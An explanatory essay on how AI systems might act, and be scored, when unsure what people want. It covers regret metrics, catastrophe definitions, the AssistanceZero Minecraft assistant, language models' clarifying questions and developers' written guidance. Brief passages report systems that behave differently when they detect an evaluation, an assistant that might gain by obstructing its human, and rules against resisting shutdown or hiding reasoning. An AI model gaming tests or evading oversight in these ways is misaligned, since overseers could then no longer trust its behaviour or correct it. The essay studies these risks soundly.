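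The standard method penalises bad luck but not doubt about values. A system using it could be very careful about an unreliable bridge but not at all careful about whether anyone's values favour building one. BROIL, the method that blends the average with the bad cases, does roughly the reverse, since it averages over luck first and then applies its caution to uncertainty about the goals. Dietrich and Jabarian prove that all such methods agree only for someone who is certain that a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes. The mean-reward calculations for the kitchen robot made that assumption, so the choice between methods didn't arise there.

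### Should moral uncertainty matter at all?

Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson reject all these rules. As Makins summarises their view, people ought to do what the true moral theory requires, even if they are unsure which theory that is. Risberg's *Ethics and the Question of What to Do* adds the puzzle that someone who doesn't know what they ought to do, and asks what they ought to do now, seems to be asking for what they already don't know.

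This is partly right. A system that is 90% sure that some group's suffering doesn't matter may be wrong to neglect that group, and following its probabilities correctly is no excuse. But a system that doesn't know the true theory can't follow the rule "do what the true theory requires", just as it can't minimise its regret under an unknown goal, so a designer still has to write a policy that it can follow.

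The rule also makes moral learning pointless. If an action is right by the true theory, finding out which theory is true can't make it any more right. Jeffrey Sanford Russell's *The Value of Normative Information* (2021) starts instead from the idea that learning what is right should be worth something, and shows that some of the usual rules also fail this test. In its example, Rita can keep an item worth 32 or risk it on a fair coin flip for a prize worth 96. She gives equal probability to expected utility theory and to Buchak's risk-weighted theory with squared probabilities. She can also ask an oracle for free which theory is correct, and then follow it.

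| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 |
| Keep the item | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask, then choose | 40 | 22 | 31 |

Expected choiceworthiness ranks asking for free advice last. Following the favourite theory rejects it too, because both theories rate asking below gambling. But each theory's score for asking also covers what Rita will do if that theory is false. Jeffrey Russell suggests counting each theory's score only in the case where that theory is correct. Asking is then worth 48 if expected utility theory is right and 32 if the other theory is, for an average of 40, which makes it the best option.

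The drawback of this repair is that a risk-averse agent sometimes prefers not to learn a fact, because the fact might mislead it. Jeffrey Russell proves that as long as risk aversion might be rational, nobody can always welcome both moral and factual information. So a designer who wants a system always willing to learn about values must either rule out risk aversion from the start or accept that the system will sometimes avoid facts.

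### Acting without a complete ranking

A policy has to specify what the system does in every situation, even when the options can't be compared. The robot serves the rich risotto, the light one or nothing, and serving nothing is also a choice. One could therefore argue that incomplete preferences are only a stage on the way to a complete ranking, which the system has to supply whenever it acts. Eckersley suggests that a system that can't rank its options might instead do nothing, ask for supervision, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the options as equally good, or do research to break the tie, but considers none of these responses ideal.

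Treating the options as equally good can leave everyone worse off. Suppose the robot plans to serve the rich risotto with better stock. Because it can't rank this against the light one, it swaps to the light one, and then for the same reason to the rich one without the better stock. Each swap is permissible, but the result is worse than the original plan on both counts. The robot can prevent this by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything worse. It can also settle on a fixed weight for taste, serving the rich risotto if the weight is above 5/9 and the light one if it is below.

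If a system can randomise, any policy that can't be improved on both taste and health at once is the best policy for some fixed weighting of the two. Someone who watched only the system's actions could therefore always describe it as having a complete ranking. But the evidence about the human doesn't determine the weighting, so somebody has to choose it. A system that records which comparisons are open can leave that choice to her. If she asks for the rich risotto tonight, the system should serve it, but it shouldn't conclude that she has preferred rich dishes all along.

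## How can policies be compared when the true goal is unknown?

A designer choosing probabilities, a decision rule or a weight for taste against health wants to know which choice leads to the better policy. Finding out requires scoring the policies against a goal. In a video game, the evaluator can use the game's points. When the goal is uncertain, the evaluator has to score each policy under many candidate goals and combine the results, and different ways of combining them can rank the same policies differently.

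Suppose an evaluator is 95% sure that Goal 1 is the human's true goal in the kitchen example. Without a robot, the human would cook the usual recipe herself, which is worth only 2 to her because she dislikes cooking.

| Yardstick | New recipe | Usual recipe | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 9.1 | 3 | 8.65 |
| Expected regret (lower is better) | 0.55 | 6.65 | 1 |
| Average regret in the worst 10% of cases (lower is better) | 5.5 | 7 | 1 |
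| Gain over having no robot | 7.1 | 1 | 6.65 |

Expected regret always ranks policies in the same order as expected value, because it equals a fixed number (here 9.65, the average result of a robot that knows the goal) minus the expected value. Judging policies only by their worst cases changes the order and puts asking first. The order also depends on whether the evaluator uses the worst results or the worst regrets. In the worst 10% of results, the usual recipe scores 3 and the new one scores 1, so the usual recipe is better. But it is worse when judged by the worst 10% of regrets, with a regret of 7 compared with 5.5, because it almost always gives up a dinner worth 7 points more.

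The last row also ranks policies in the same order as expected value, but zero there represents having no robot, so a policy with a negative number is worse than no robot.

### Regret without a baseline

Suppose a very capable system could achieve 1,000 at best and −1,000 at worst. Carrying on without it is worth 10, and a world stripped of everything people have built is worth 0. If one policy is worth 12 and another is worth 0, their regrets, or how far they fall short of the best possible value, are 988 and 1,000. Some researchers divide regret by the distance between the best and worst possible values, which gives 0.494 and 0.5. The two policies then look almost equally mediocre, even though the first slightly improves on the present and the second destroys everything of value.

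Marklund and colleagues object to both ends of this scale in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. A policy can fall short of the best and still do a lot of good. A capable and malicious system would achieve the worst possible value, but most researchers worry about systems that pursue something unrelated to human wishes and do harm as a by-product. People who cut down a rainforest harm its animals, but far less than people who set out to torture them would.

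They propose two other reference points. The baseline value is the expected value if nobody deploys the system and the world carries on. The orthogonal value is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. A policy's performance is then catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

value ≤ (1 − η) × baseline value + η × orthogonal value

If the baseline is 10 and the orthogonal value is 0, a policy worth 7.5 is catastrophic to degree 0.25, because it loses a quarter of the difference in value between the present and an arbitrary world. A robot that knocks over a vase also lowers the value below the baseline, but only by a tiny fraction of that difference.

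#### Whose uncertainty the score contains

The averages in this definition use the designer's probabilities instead of the machine's. Marklund and colleagues distinguish two reasons for the designer's doubt. Empirical uncertainty comes from missing facts about the world. Specification uncertainty comes from not having done the work of writing something down. They assume that doubt about the reward function is entirely of the second kind: with enough time, the designer could write out their own preferences as a computer program, but beforehand they can't tell which program it would be. (This leaves out people with incomplete preferences, who might never arrive at such a program.)

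The policy is uncertain too, because it depends on what the designer will manage to specify, so the score applies to a way of building a system before anyone has built it.

#### A grid and a city

Their mathematical example is a grid of 48 by 48 cells whose edges wrap around. One randomly placed cell is good and another is bad. With d₊ and d₋ as the numbers of steps to the good and bad cells, each cell has the reward

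e^(−d₊²/50) − e^(−d₋²/50)

Either special cell could be anywhere, so every cell has a mean reward of 0. A path that ignores the special cells' locations therefore has an average value of 0, which is the orthogonal value.

People have been improving the present state, so it isn't random in this way. It starts at a random cell within M steps of the good one, where M averages 9.6. If nobody deploys a system, people move it one step closer 80% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable start and 3.7 from further improvement. No cell is worth more than 1, so no policy can total more than 10. In this world, a perfect system could therefore add at most about 2.2, while one unrelated to human wishes would lose about 7.8.

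Losing 7.8 points on a grid doesn't sound like a catastrophe, so the next example uses the building game Minecraft. A player has spent a long time on a city, and the designer is considering adding an AI assistant. The designer has in mind an ideal city and a most hated one, in which every building looks like a giant spider.

The definition makes "unrelated to what the designer wants" precise by using the simplest probability distribution over courses of events, the one with the shortest program, and requiring it to be independent of the true reward function. For a Minecraft world with a billion cells and 440 kinds of block, a program of 12 symbols (leaving out the parts common to all such programs) can make every arrangement equally likely. Nearly all of these are rubble with no buildings. Another very short program fills the world with air. It seems very unlikely that any program this short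 could describe a beautiful city or a city of spiders. The orthogonal value is therefore far below the baseline but far above the worst case.

The argument is informal and depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the ideal city has the shortest program. Marklund and colleagues regard such languages as pathological and expect all common ones to give similar results. They first tried to define the lower reference point as the result of a supremely competent system with an unrelated goal, but that required knowing what such a system would do. They also rejected random actions, because an assistant that presses buttons at random barely damages the city and would score only slightly below the baseline.

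Because the definition uses an average, a good chance of great success can outweigh a risk of catastrophe, which matters for the choice of policy. With the earlier figures, a system with a 90% chance of achieving 100 and a 10% chance of destroying everything, which counts as 0, has an expected value of 90. That is nine times the baseline, so the system isn't catastrophic to any degree under the definition.

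### The bad tail of regret

An evaluator can catch such cases by looking at the distribution of regret instead of its average. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this for robots that learn from demonstrations, such as a hospital robot that has watched people lift patients out of bed. Their method has three steps:

1. It uses Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to draw many reward functions that could explain the demonstrations.
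2. Under each one, it calculates the policy's regret.
3. It sorts the regrets and reports one near the top, such as the regret that 95% of the reward functions don't exceed. To allow for sampling error, it moves a few places up the list. With 1,000 samples, it takes the 961st instead of the 950th.

To make the regrets comparable, the method scales each reward function so that the absolute values of its weights add up to 1.

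In one test, the evaluator received a single demonstration in which a car changed lanes at random on a busy highway without a collision. It then had to rank three policies. The first avoided collisions but preferred the right-hand lane, the second stayed on the road but ignored other cars, and the third tried to hit them.

| Policy | Collisions | Upper limit on regret, worst case | Upper limit on regret, 95% of goals |
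|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, keeps right | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Aims for other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case limit ranks the only safe policy last. It assumes that the true goal depends only on the feature that differs most between the policy and the demonstration, which for the safe policy is the choice of lane. The 95% limit ranks all three policies correctly because few goals that depend only on lanes would explain why the demonstrator kept avoiding cars.

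On 200 random grid worlds, the 95% limit after one demonstration was above the true regret by 0.94 on average and below it in about 2% of cases. An older formula would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to give an equally tight limit. But the method relies on a setting for the demonstrator's competence. When this was set to near-perfect skill but the demonstrator acted at random a fifth of the time, the limit was often below the true regret. Brown and Niekum also assumed that all reward functions were equally likely at the start and left other priors to future work.

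Calculating regret is slow because the evaluator has to find the best policy for every sampled goal. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) instead reports a low percentile of the policy's value across the sampled goals. If every reward function is a weighted sum of the same features, the evaluator can measure once how much of each feature the policy produces, then multiply those amounts by each goal's weights to get the policy's value under that goal. Drawing 100,000 reward functions for an Atari game took about five minutes on a laptop.

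### Does the difference in uncertainty matter?

The ability to score any policy under any set of probabilities also allows a direct test of whether two degrees of uncertainty call for different policies. The evaluator chooses the best policy under one description of the uncertainty, scores it under another, and reports the loss:

loss = (best value possible under the second description) − (value, under the second description, of the policy chosen under the first)

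This resembles regret, but the evaluator can calculate it because it compares two descriptions the evaluator has, rather than one of them with the unknown truth. Here are the results for the kitchen.

| Probability of Goal 1 used to choose | Policy chosen | Loss if 0.1 is right | Loss if 0.6 is right | Loss if 0.85 is right | Loss if 0.95 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Usual recipe | 0 | 3.2 | 4.95 | 6.1 |
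| 0.6 or 0.85 | Ask first | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | New recipe | 9.2 | 3.4 | 0.65 | 0 |

A designer doesn't need to decide between 0.6 and 0.85, because the robot asks in both cases. Confusing 0.85 with 0.95 changes the policy but loses less than a point, whichever is right. Using 0.95 when 0.6 is right loses 3.4 points, so the choice between those two values deserves more study.

The test also works for different forms of uncertainty. Suppose the evaluator's probability is 0.7, and a designer has replaced the two goals with a fixed specification equal to their mean. The robot cooks the new recipe, which has an expected reward of 4.6, although asking has an expected reward of 6.9, so the loss is 2.3. If the robot has no way to ask, the loss is 0, as the mean-reward result implies. If the designer instead discards the probabilities and uses maximin, the robot cooks the usual recipe,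 which loses 6.1 if the evaluator's probability is 0.95.

A loss of zero holds only for the options the evaluator included, so the evaluator has to repeat the test if a new option becomes available.

### Scores with a limit on failure

*Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) proposes a standard procedure for this kind of evaluation. A simulator draws many possible worlds and many possible settings of people's values, and runs the policy in each. The evaluator then calculates the policy's expected utility, its probability of breaking a stated limit, and its average loss in the worst cases. A policy that exceeds the permitted risk is inadmissible, however high its expected utility. The system uses the admissible policy with the highest expected utility. If no policy is admissible, it refers the decision to a person or does nothing.

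In the paper's worked example, a policy runs for 20 steps, each with a 2% chance that conditions become permanently bad. A bold policy earns 1.2 per normal step and a cautious one earns 1. Both lose 2 per bad step, and the bold policy loses another 10 when conditions become bad. A total of −40 or less counts as a violation.

| | Bold policy | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 8.75 | 8.87 |
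| Probability of a violation | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of runs | 47.4 | 37.6 |

A rule that permits violations in at most 5% of runs excludes the bold policy, although the two policies have similar averages. The example is less convincing than it looks, because the cautious policy has the higher average and would win without the rule. The figures also depend on where the limit is set. The cautious policy reaches exactly −40 if conditions turn bad immediately, so with a limit of −41 it would never violate the rule. Duffey accepts this dependence and treats thresholds as decisions for institutions to make and defend.

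More importantly for uncertain goals, the example keeps people's values fixed and varies only the world. The kitchen example can show what happens when the values are uncertain. Suppose a dinner worth less than 0 counts as a violation and the permitted probability of a violation is 1%. At p = 0.95, the new recipe has a 5% chance of a violation, so the robot asks, even though the new recipe has the highest average value.

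#### Many requirements instead of one goal

Evaluators may find it easier to list specific requirements than to state complete goals. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) describe each requirement by a measure of failure, the situations in which to apply it, and an acceptable level of failure. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to resemble human driving on ordinary roads, and another to avoid collisions in dangerous situations. Exceeding the first requirement can't make up for failing the second, which can count heavily even if dangerous situations are rare.

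The designer trains the system on some requirements and tests it on others drawn from the same source. To certify a finished policy, the evaluator draws n new requirements, tries k examples of each, and accepts the policy only if it passes all of them, where

n = 2 ln(1/δ)/ε and k = ln 2/(2m²)

Suppose failure rates run from 0 to 1 and the evaluator wants to detect failure rates more than m = 0.1 above the acceptable level. With ε = δ = 0.05, the evaluator needs 120 requirements and 35 examples of each, or 4,200 examples in all. A policy that fails more than 5% of all requirements by more than 0.1 has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. If the designer uses the results to improve the policy, the next test needs new requirements.

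This test is practical and doesn't need a single true goal. But it treats every failed requirement alike, so a policy could pass while failing the one requirement in a hundred that prevents a disaster. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also stress that their guarantees are relative to the source of the requirements. A thousand nearly identical requirements may leave something important untested.

### Testing a system with a few questions

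An older paper, *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020), proposes a short exam that would show whether a robot's policy is good enough by a human's standards, instead of scoring the policy. A policy is good enough if its regret is at most ε from every starting state, which is also how Berdoz and Wattenhofer define an approximately aligned policy.

The exam can be short because the robot doesn't need to have the same reward function as the human. It only needs one that leads to policies she would also consider best. Suppose that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same features, and let w be the robot's weights. For each state, the examiner compares an action a that is best for the human with an action b that isn't. Let Φ(a) and Φ(b) list how much of each feature would follow from each action. The robot passes if

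w · (Φ(a) − Φ(b)) > 0

for every such pair. Most of these conditions follow from a few others, so the examiner can drop them. The inequality has to be strict, to exclude a robot that gives everything the same score.

In a small island example, reaching the destination earns 50 points, an ordinary step loses 1 and a step into the water loses 50. Two questions are enough to test a robot there: whether it would rather reach the destination than keep walking, and whether it would rather walk than enter the water. In a driving simulation, the researchers collected 100 preferences from a simulated human and reduced them to a six-question test that classified every robot correctly. In a pilot with real human preferences, the test was right 72% of the time.

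Brown and colleagues also prove that two questions can cover every environment with the same states and human reward function. This is less practical than it sounds, because for each question the examiner must design a special environment and read off the robot's entire policy in it.

The larger assumption is that the robot acts rationally on a reward function and that its answers reveal that function. If the examiner can only watch individual actions, no finite test proves exact agreement, because the robot might act differently the next time. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related point about systems that can detect signs of an evaluation and behave differently in response. Tests of behaviour can still expose violations, but a clean record may fit several different underlying goals. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026),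 confirming that a policy meets a strict safety requirement is, in some settings, coNP-complete. Nobody knows an efficient general method for problems in this class, even though a single violation is easy to check once found. This result concerns the hardest cases, and a particular policy may be much easier to verify.

The exam also leaves the human with the original difficulty of identifying the true goal. She must know her own reward function or answer enough questions for someone to estimate it, and any error in the estimate carries over into the answer key.

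### Every score depends on somebody's prior

A designer who is wrongly sure of a goal will choose a reckless policy and then rate it highly, using the same probabilities for both. In the kitchen example, raising p from 0.95 to 0.995 lowers the new recipe's chance of a violation to 0.5%. The recipe then meets the 1% limit and has the highest average, though neither it nor the human has changed.

Marklund and colleagues allow the probabilities to come from a third party, which might expose an overconfident designer. Duffey replies that every evaluation depends on assumptions, and that it is better to state them so others can inspect them. That is true, but stating a bad prior doesn't improve it. Publishing the losses under several priors would be more useful, because readers could see which disagreements affect the choice of policy.

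A more ambitious reply is to look for guarantees that hold under every prior. Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, study a system that repeats a task many times in an environment it doesn't know. They start from a learning method whose total regret stays below a limit B, except with probability δ, in every possible environment. Whatever probabilities an evaluator gives to the environments, the chance of exceeding B is then still at most δ, since an average of numbers no larger than δ is no larger than δ. The average regret in the worst fraction f of cases is therefore at most

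B + (largest possible regret) × δ/f

and choosing a small enough δ makes the second term negligible.

This answers the objection, but the limit can be too high to be useful, even in a small problem. With three states, two actions, ten steps per attempt and f = 5%, it is still above the largest possible regret after a billion attempts. The method also knows the reward function from the start and has to learn only how the environment works. A system that is unsure of the goal and receives no evidence about it can't do nearly as well. If the kitchen robot can't ask, its best guarantee comes from choosing the new recipe at random with probability 7/18, which gives an expected regret of about 4.3 whichever goal is right.

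If the robot can ask, it has a much better guarantee. Whatever the probability of Goal 1, asking scores at most 1 point below the best policy, so an evaluator can recommend it without defending a prior over the two goals. But if the human is allergic to an ingredient in both dishes, neither goal is right, and asking her to choose between them won't protect her.

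## Do trained AI systems act differently when they are unsure what people want?

The kitchen robot asks because its designer gave it two goals, a probability for each and a rule for using them. Developers instead build modern language models with deep learning, in which a training procedure adjusts the numbers in a large neural network until its outputs score well. The developers don't choose how the trained network arrives at its outputs.

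Rohin Shah, who otherwise likes assistance games, thinks this is the main obstacle to using them. In Shah's account, deep learning searches for a program that does well in training, and the intelligence is in that program rather than in the search. For the safety arguments about uncertainty to apply, the program would have to keep track of what people might want and narrow it down by observing them. Designers don't know how to write that in, and can only constrain what the program does on the training inputs. Many programs would behave identically on those inputs, and only some of them reason about uncertain goals. Shah would be more hopeful if advanced AI were coming from systems that plan or search explicitly.

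A network might act as though it weighed several goals without containing a list of them, so it makes sense to look for evidence in its behaviour. Suppose two robots both ask for clarification when the human says "make something nice" and Goal 1 has a probability of 0.7. One weighs probabilities and consequences, as in the earlier calculations. The other has learned to ask whenever an order is vague. We can tell them apart by changing the situation while keeping the wording of the order the same.

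| Change to the kitchen | Robot that weighs its uncertainty | Robot that reacts to vague orders |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier dinners raise the probability of Goal 1 to 0.95 | Stops asking | Still asks |
| As above, but a mistake is now worth −30 instead of −8 | Asks again | Still asks |
| Asking subtracts 5 instead of 1, at the original 0.7 | Stops asking | Still asks |
| The new recipe is better under both goals | Stops asking | Still asks |

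A rate of asking that follows the middle column is evidence for Shah's assistance-like program, and a flat rate is evidence against it. Even a perfect score wouldn't prove much about situations very unlike the ones in the test. It would help if researchers could also find a quantity inside the network that tracks how open the question is, and show that changing this quantity makes the system ask more or less.

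### An assistant that has to guess the house

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, avoided part of Shah's problem by building the uncertainty into the network. They trained an assistant for a simplified Minecraft in which a human builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and each holds air or one of nine kinds of block. Both players gain 1 point when either places or breaks a block correctly and lose 1 point for every mistake. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

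The assistant can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. It can't ask questions, and it learns about the house by watching. If it is 60% sure that a block belongs somewhere, placing the block there gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. At 40%, placing it loses 0.2 points on average, so the assistant does better to wait for the human to reveal more. Some jobs, such as digging out the foundation, require very little knowledge of the plan, while the final decorations require a lot.

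Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning that works directly from the rewards, failed at this. Most of the assistant's early blocks were wrong, so it mainly learned to leave blocks alone and ended up building almost nothing. It kept doing nothing even after the human had built most of the house, so its apparent caution was not a response to uncertainty. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by preventing the human from building.

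Their own method extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by simulating possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero needs to know the result and the reward of every move it simulates. In an assistance game, the result also depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on the hidden goal. The new network therefore predicts both. For each position in the world, it gives a probability for every type of block in the finished house, and it also predicts the human's next action. The search then scores a simulated move by

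Σ over houses θ of P(θ | everything seen so far) × (reward of the move if θ is the goal)

This is the mean reward again, but "everything seen so far" includes the human's simulated moves. The probabilities therefore change as the search simulates further ahead, so the assistant can plan around what it would learn.

In tests with a simulated human on houses that the assistant had never seen, the results were as follows.

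| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

The last row matters most for Shah's objection. After training, the network did just as well when it chose its moves without simulating anything. So a learned program can learn behaviour that explicit planning under uncertainty produced during training. However, the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, and the network had practised predicting the goal throughout training. A network trained in the ordinary way might never learn this behaviour.

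The assistant also had to train with a realistic partner. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared eight simulated humans with them. In three minutes, simulated humans that maximised reward finished about 80% of a house, while real people finished 25%. Those that copied recorded moves finished only about 9%, because small errors built up. Those that combined copying with planning finished 26%, and assistants trained with them generally did best. Assistants trained with the reward-maximising simulated humans did worst, which fits the earlier warnings about modelling people as rational.

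#### Comparison with the usual training methods

Language models usually begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict human text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains them to imitate good replies. Laidlaw and colleagues trained Minecraft assistants with versions of these two methods. The pretrained assistant learned to predict human moves from 10,000 simulated sessions and acted only when it was confident of the next move. The SFT assistant then learned from recordings of a skilled human helper. The researchers left out RLHF, which is further training on human ratings, because it is hard to judge single moves such as a step to the left.

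A more realistic simulated human needed 245 building actions when working alone, 240 with the pretrained assistant, 241 with the SFT assistant, and 179 with the AssistanceZero assistant.

The pretrained assistant also holds back when it is unsure, but it responds to uncertainty about the human's next move rather than the human's goal. If the human is equally likely to place any of 40 wall blocks next, each has only a 2.5% chance, even though all 40 belong in the house. An assistant that waits until it can predict the next move will do nothing, while one that tracks the goal can start on the wall. This probably explains part of the large gap.

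After a practice round, sixteen people then each built the same house four times, in random order: alone, with the SFT assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an expert human helper. They rated the SFT assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that when they broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often broke the rest.

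None of these comparisons isolates the effect of uncertainty. Unlike the SFT assistant, AssistanceZero had also practised by trial and error with a simulated partner. A sharper test would have the same assistant plan only for the house it considers most probable.

Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train language models in a similar way. Chat messages would be the moves, and written descriptions of tasks would be the hidden goals. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task by the end of the conversation. The assistant could then be rewarded for a good question several messages later, whereas ordinary RLHF rates one reply at a time and so discourages questions. Goals written in ordinary language are much harder to predict than blocks on a grid. If designers dropped the explicit prediction for that reason, Shah's objection would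 apply in full.

### Do language models ask?

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten language models on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous. A typical ambiguous question is "Who played Annie?", because different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and included two versions each of Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5, all well behind today's best.

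When Su and Cardie told the models to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of them recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the questions to answer, the models almost always answered without asking for clarification. Even the Claude models, which asked most often, did so in at most about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55% but made clarifying questions even rarer.

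The models did recognise ambiguity more often than they asked about it, but the 60–80% figure overstates how well they recognised it. Several also called more than half of the unambiguous questions ambiguous, so part of their success came from overusing that label. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, correctly classifying roughly 90% of the unambiguous questions but no more than 27% of the ambiguous ones.

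It also isn't obvious that the models should have asked more. A wrong answer about who played Annie does little harm, and a reply that names all three actresses is more useful than a question. That reply would count as an answer under Su and Cardie's categories. Rarely asking is much more worrying when the system is about to do something it can't undo.

Su and Cardie suspect that training is responsible, because human raters reward replies that look helpful, and a question looks less helpful than an answer. Simply instructing a model to ask doesn't solve the problem, according to Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*. The models they prompted either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They therefore designed a form of reinforcement learning that gives two separate rewards. One is for how well the model asks:

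reward = log P(correct answer | request and user's reply) − log P(correct answer | request)

A second, unchanging model supplies the probabilities. If the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.3 to 0.9, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If the question is vague and the probability stays at 0.3, the reward is zero. If the answer was already clear and the probability rises only from 0.85 to 0.9, the reward is about 0.06. This reward therefore depends on the degree of uncertainty. The other reward, for asking at the right time, depends only on whether the request is labeled ambiguous. Neither reward depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do.

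### Presence or degree?

The closest thing to a measure of degree comes from Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*. They point out that the same question can be ambiguous to one model and not to another. Asked who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, a model with information about both films has two answers, Sterling Holloway for 1967 and Scarlett Johansson for 2016. A model with information about only the later film has one answer and no reason to ask. Their method estimates how many answers a model has:

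1. It asks the model several times for all plausible answers.
2. For each answer, it has the model rewrite the question so that only this answer would be correct.
3. It puts the rewritten question to the model several times and keeps the answer if it comes back reliably.

Tang and colleagues then use the number of surviving answers to decide whether the system should answer, ask or abstain. On trivia questions and database requests, their method recovered the models' sets of answers more accurately than the alternatives in 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Larger models had more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of the full list. The system has no reason to ask about a reading that is missing from its set, and the same is true of a missing goal.

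This approach partly avoids Shah's objection because a separate procedure handles the uncertainty, so the network doesn't have to. But counting readings ignores their probabilities, so two readings count as two whether the odds are 50–50 or 95–5. Tang and colleagues also describe an earlier method, INTENT-SIM, that simulates what users might have meant and uses the entropy of the results to decide whether to ask for clarification. This method takes the odds into account but, like counting, ignores the stakes.

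So these experiments don't establish whether a language model left to itself asks more often when the possible meanings are closer to equally likely. Su and Cardie sorted their questions only into ambiguous and unambiguous ones, so their results can show whether a model reacts to ambiguity but not whether it reacts to the degree of ambiguity. A direct test would be easy to design. Suppose a user tells an assistant to send a file to Alex, and the address book contains two people called Alex. The experimenter could keep the wording of the request the same while varying how often the user has written to each Alex and whether the file is a lunch menu or a list of salaries. An assistant that weighs its uncertainty should ask most often when the file lists salaries and the two people are equally likely, and hardly ever when the file is a menu and one of them receives 99% of the user's messages.

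### What developers tell their models to do

Developers also write down how a model should handle an unclear request. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes what Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and the company uses it in training. It tells the model to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal. For example, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several, and someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want new content. The model should ask when there is "genuine ambiguity", but no more than necessary during simple tasks. The document also says that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, which in the kitchen example would mean that asking always has some downside.

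OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To prevent such mistakes, the assistant should consider which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. OpenAI explains in a summary that most of the spec consists of defaults that users and developers can override.

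OpenAI's instruction is closer to the value of information than a rule based only on ambiguity would be. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the user wants the old files deleted. Deleting them is worth 10 if that is right and −100 if it is wrong, for an average of −1. Asking first reduces the value of the right outcome by 1, to 9, so asking is better. Now suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the user wants folders sorted by date rather than by topic. If the right order is worth 10 and the wrong one 8, guessing is worth 9.8 on average and asking is still worth 9. The request is equally ambiguous in both cases, but asking is better only for the deletion. Askell and Carlsmith get a similar result by separately telling the model to avoid severe or irreversible harm, even on request.

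The guidance on human control, by contrast, applies regardless of how unsure the model is. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when it is confident in its own reasoning, because training is imperfect and may have given it bad values or mistaken views. The guidance therefore rests on the designers' doubt about the model rather than the model's doubt about its goal. In the off-switch game, the robot defers less as it becomes surer of its goal, but a rule like Anthropic's is meant to hold even then, as is Carey's shutdown module.

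Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which the company opened to public consultation in September 2026, follows the same approach. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the code bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning.

Shah's objection applies to written rules as much as to assistance games, because many learned programs could fit the same training examples. Askell and Carlsmith warn that Claude's behaviour may fall short of its written guidance, and a member of OpenAI's alignment team said on the company's podcast that the Model Spec often describes behaviour the models haven't yet achieved. Su and Cardie's figures don't show how far models fall short of these editions of the guidance, because the models they tested are older. Microsoft hadn't yet used its draft code in training when it published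 it, and intends the code to guide the models it develops from 2027 onwards.
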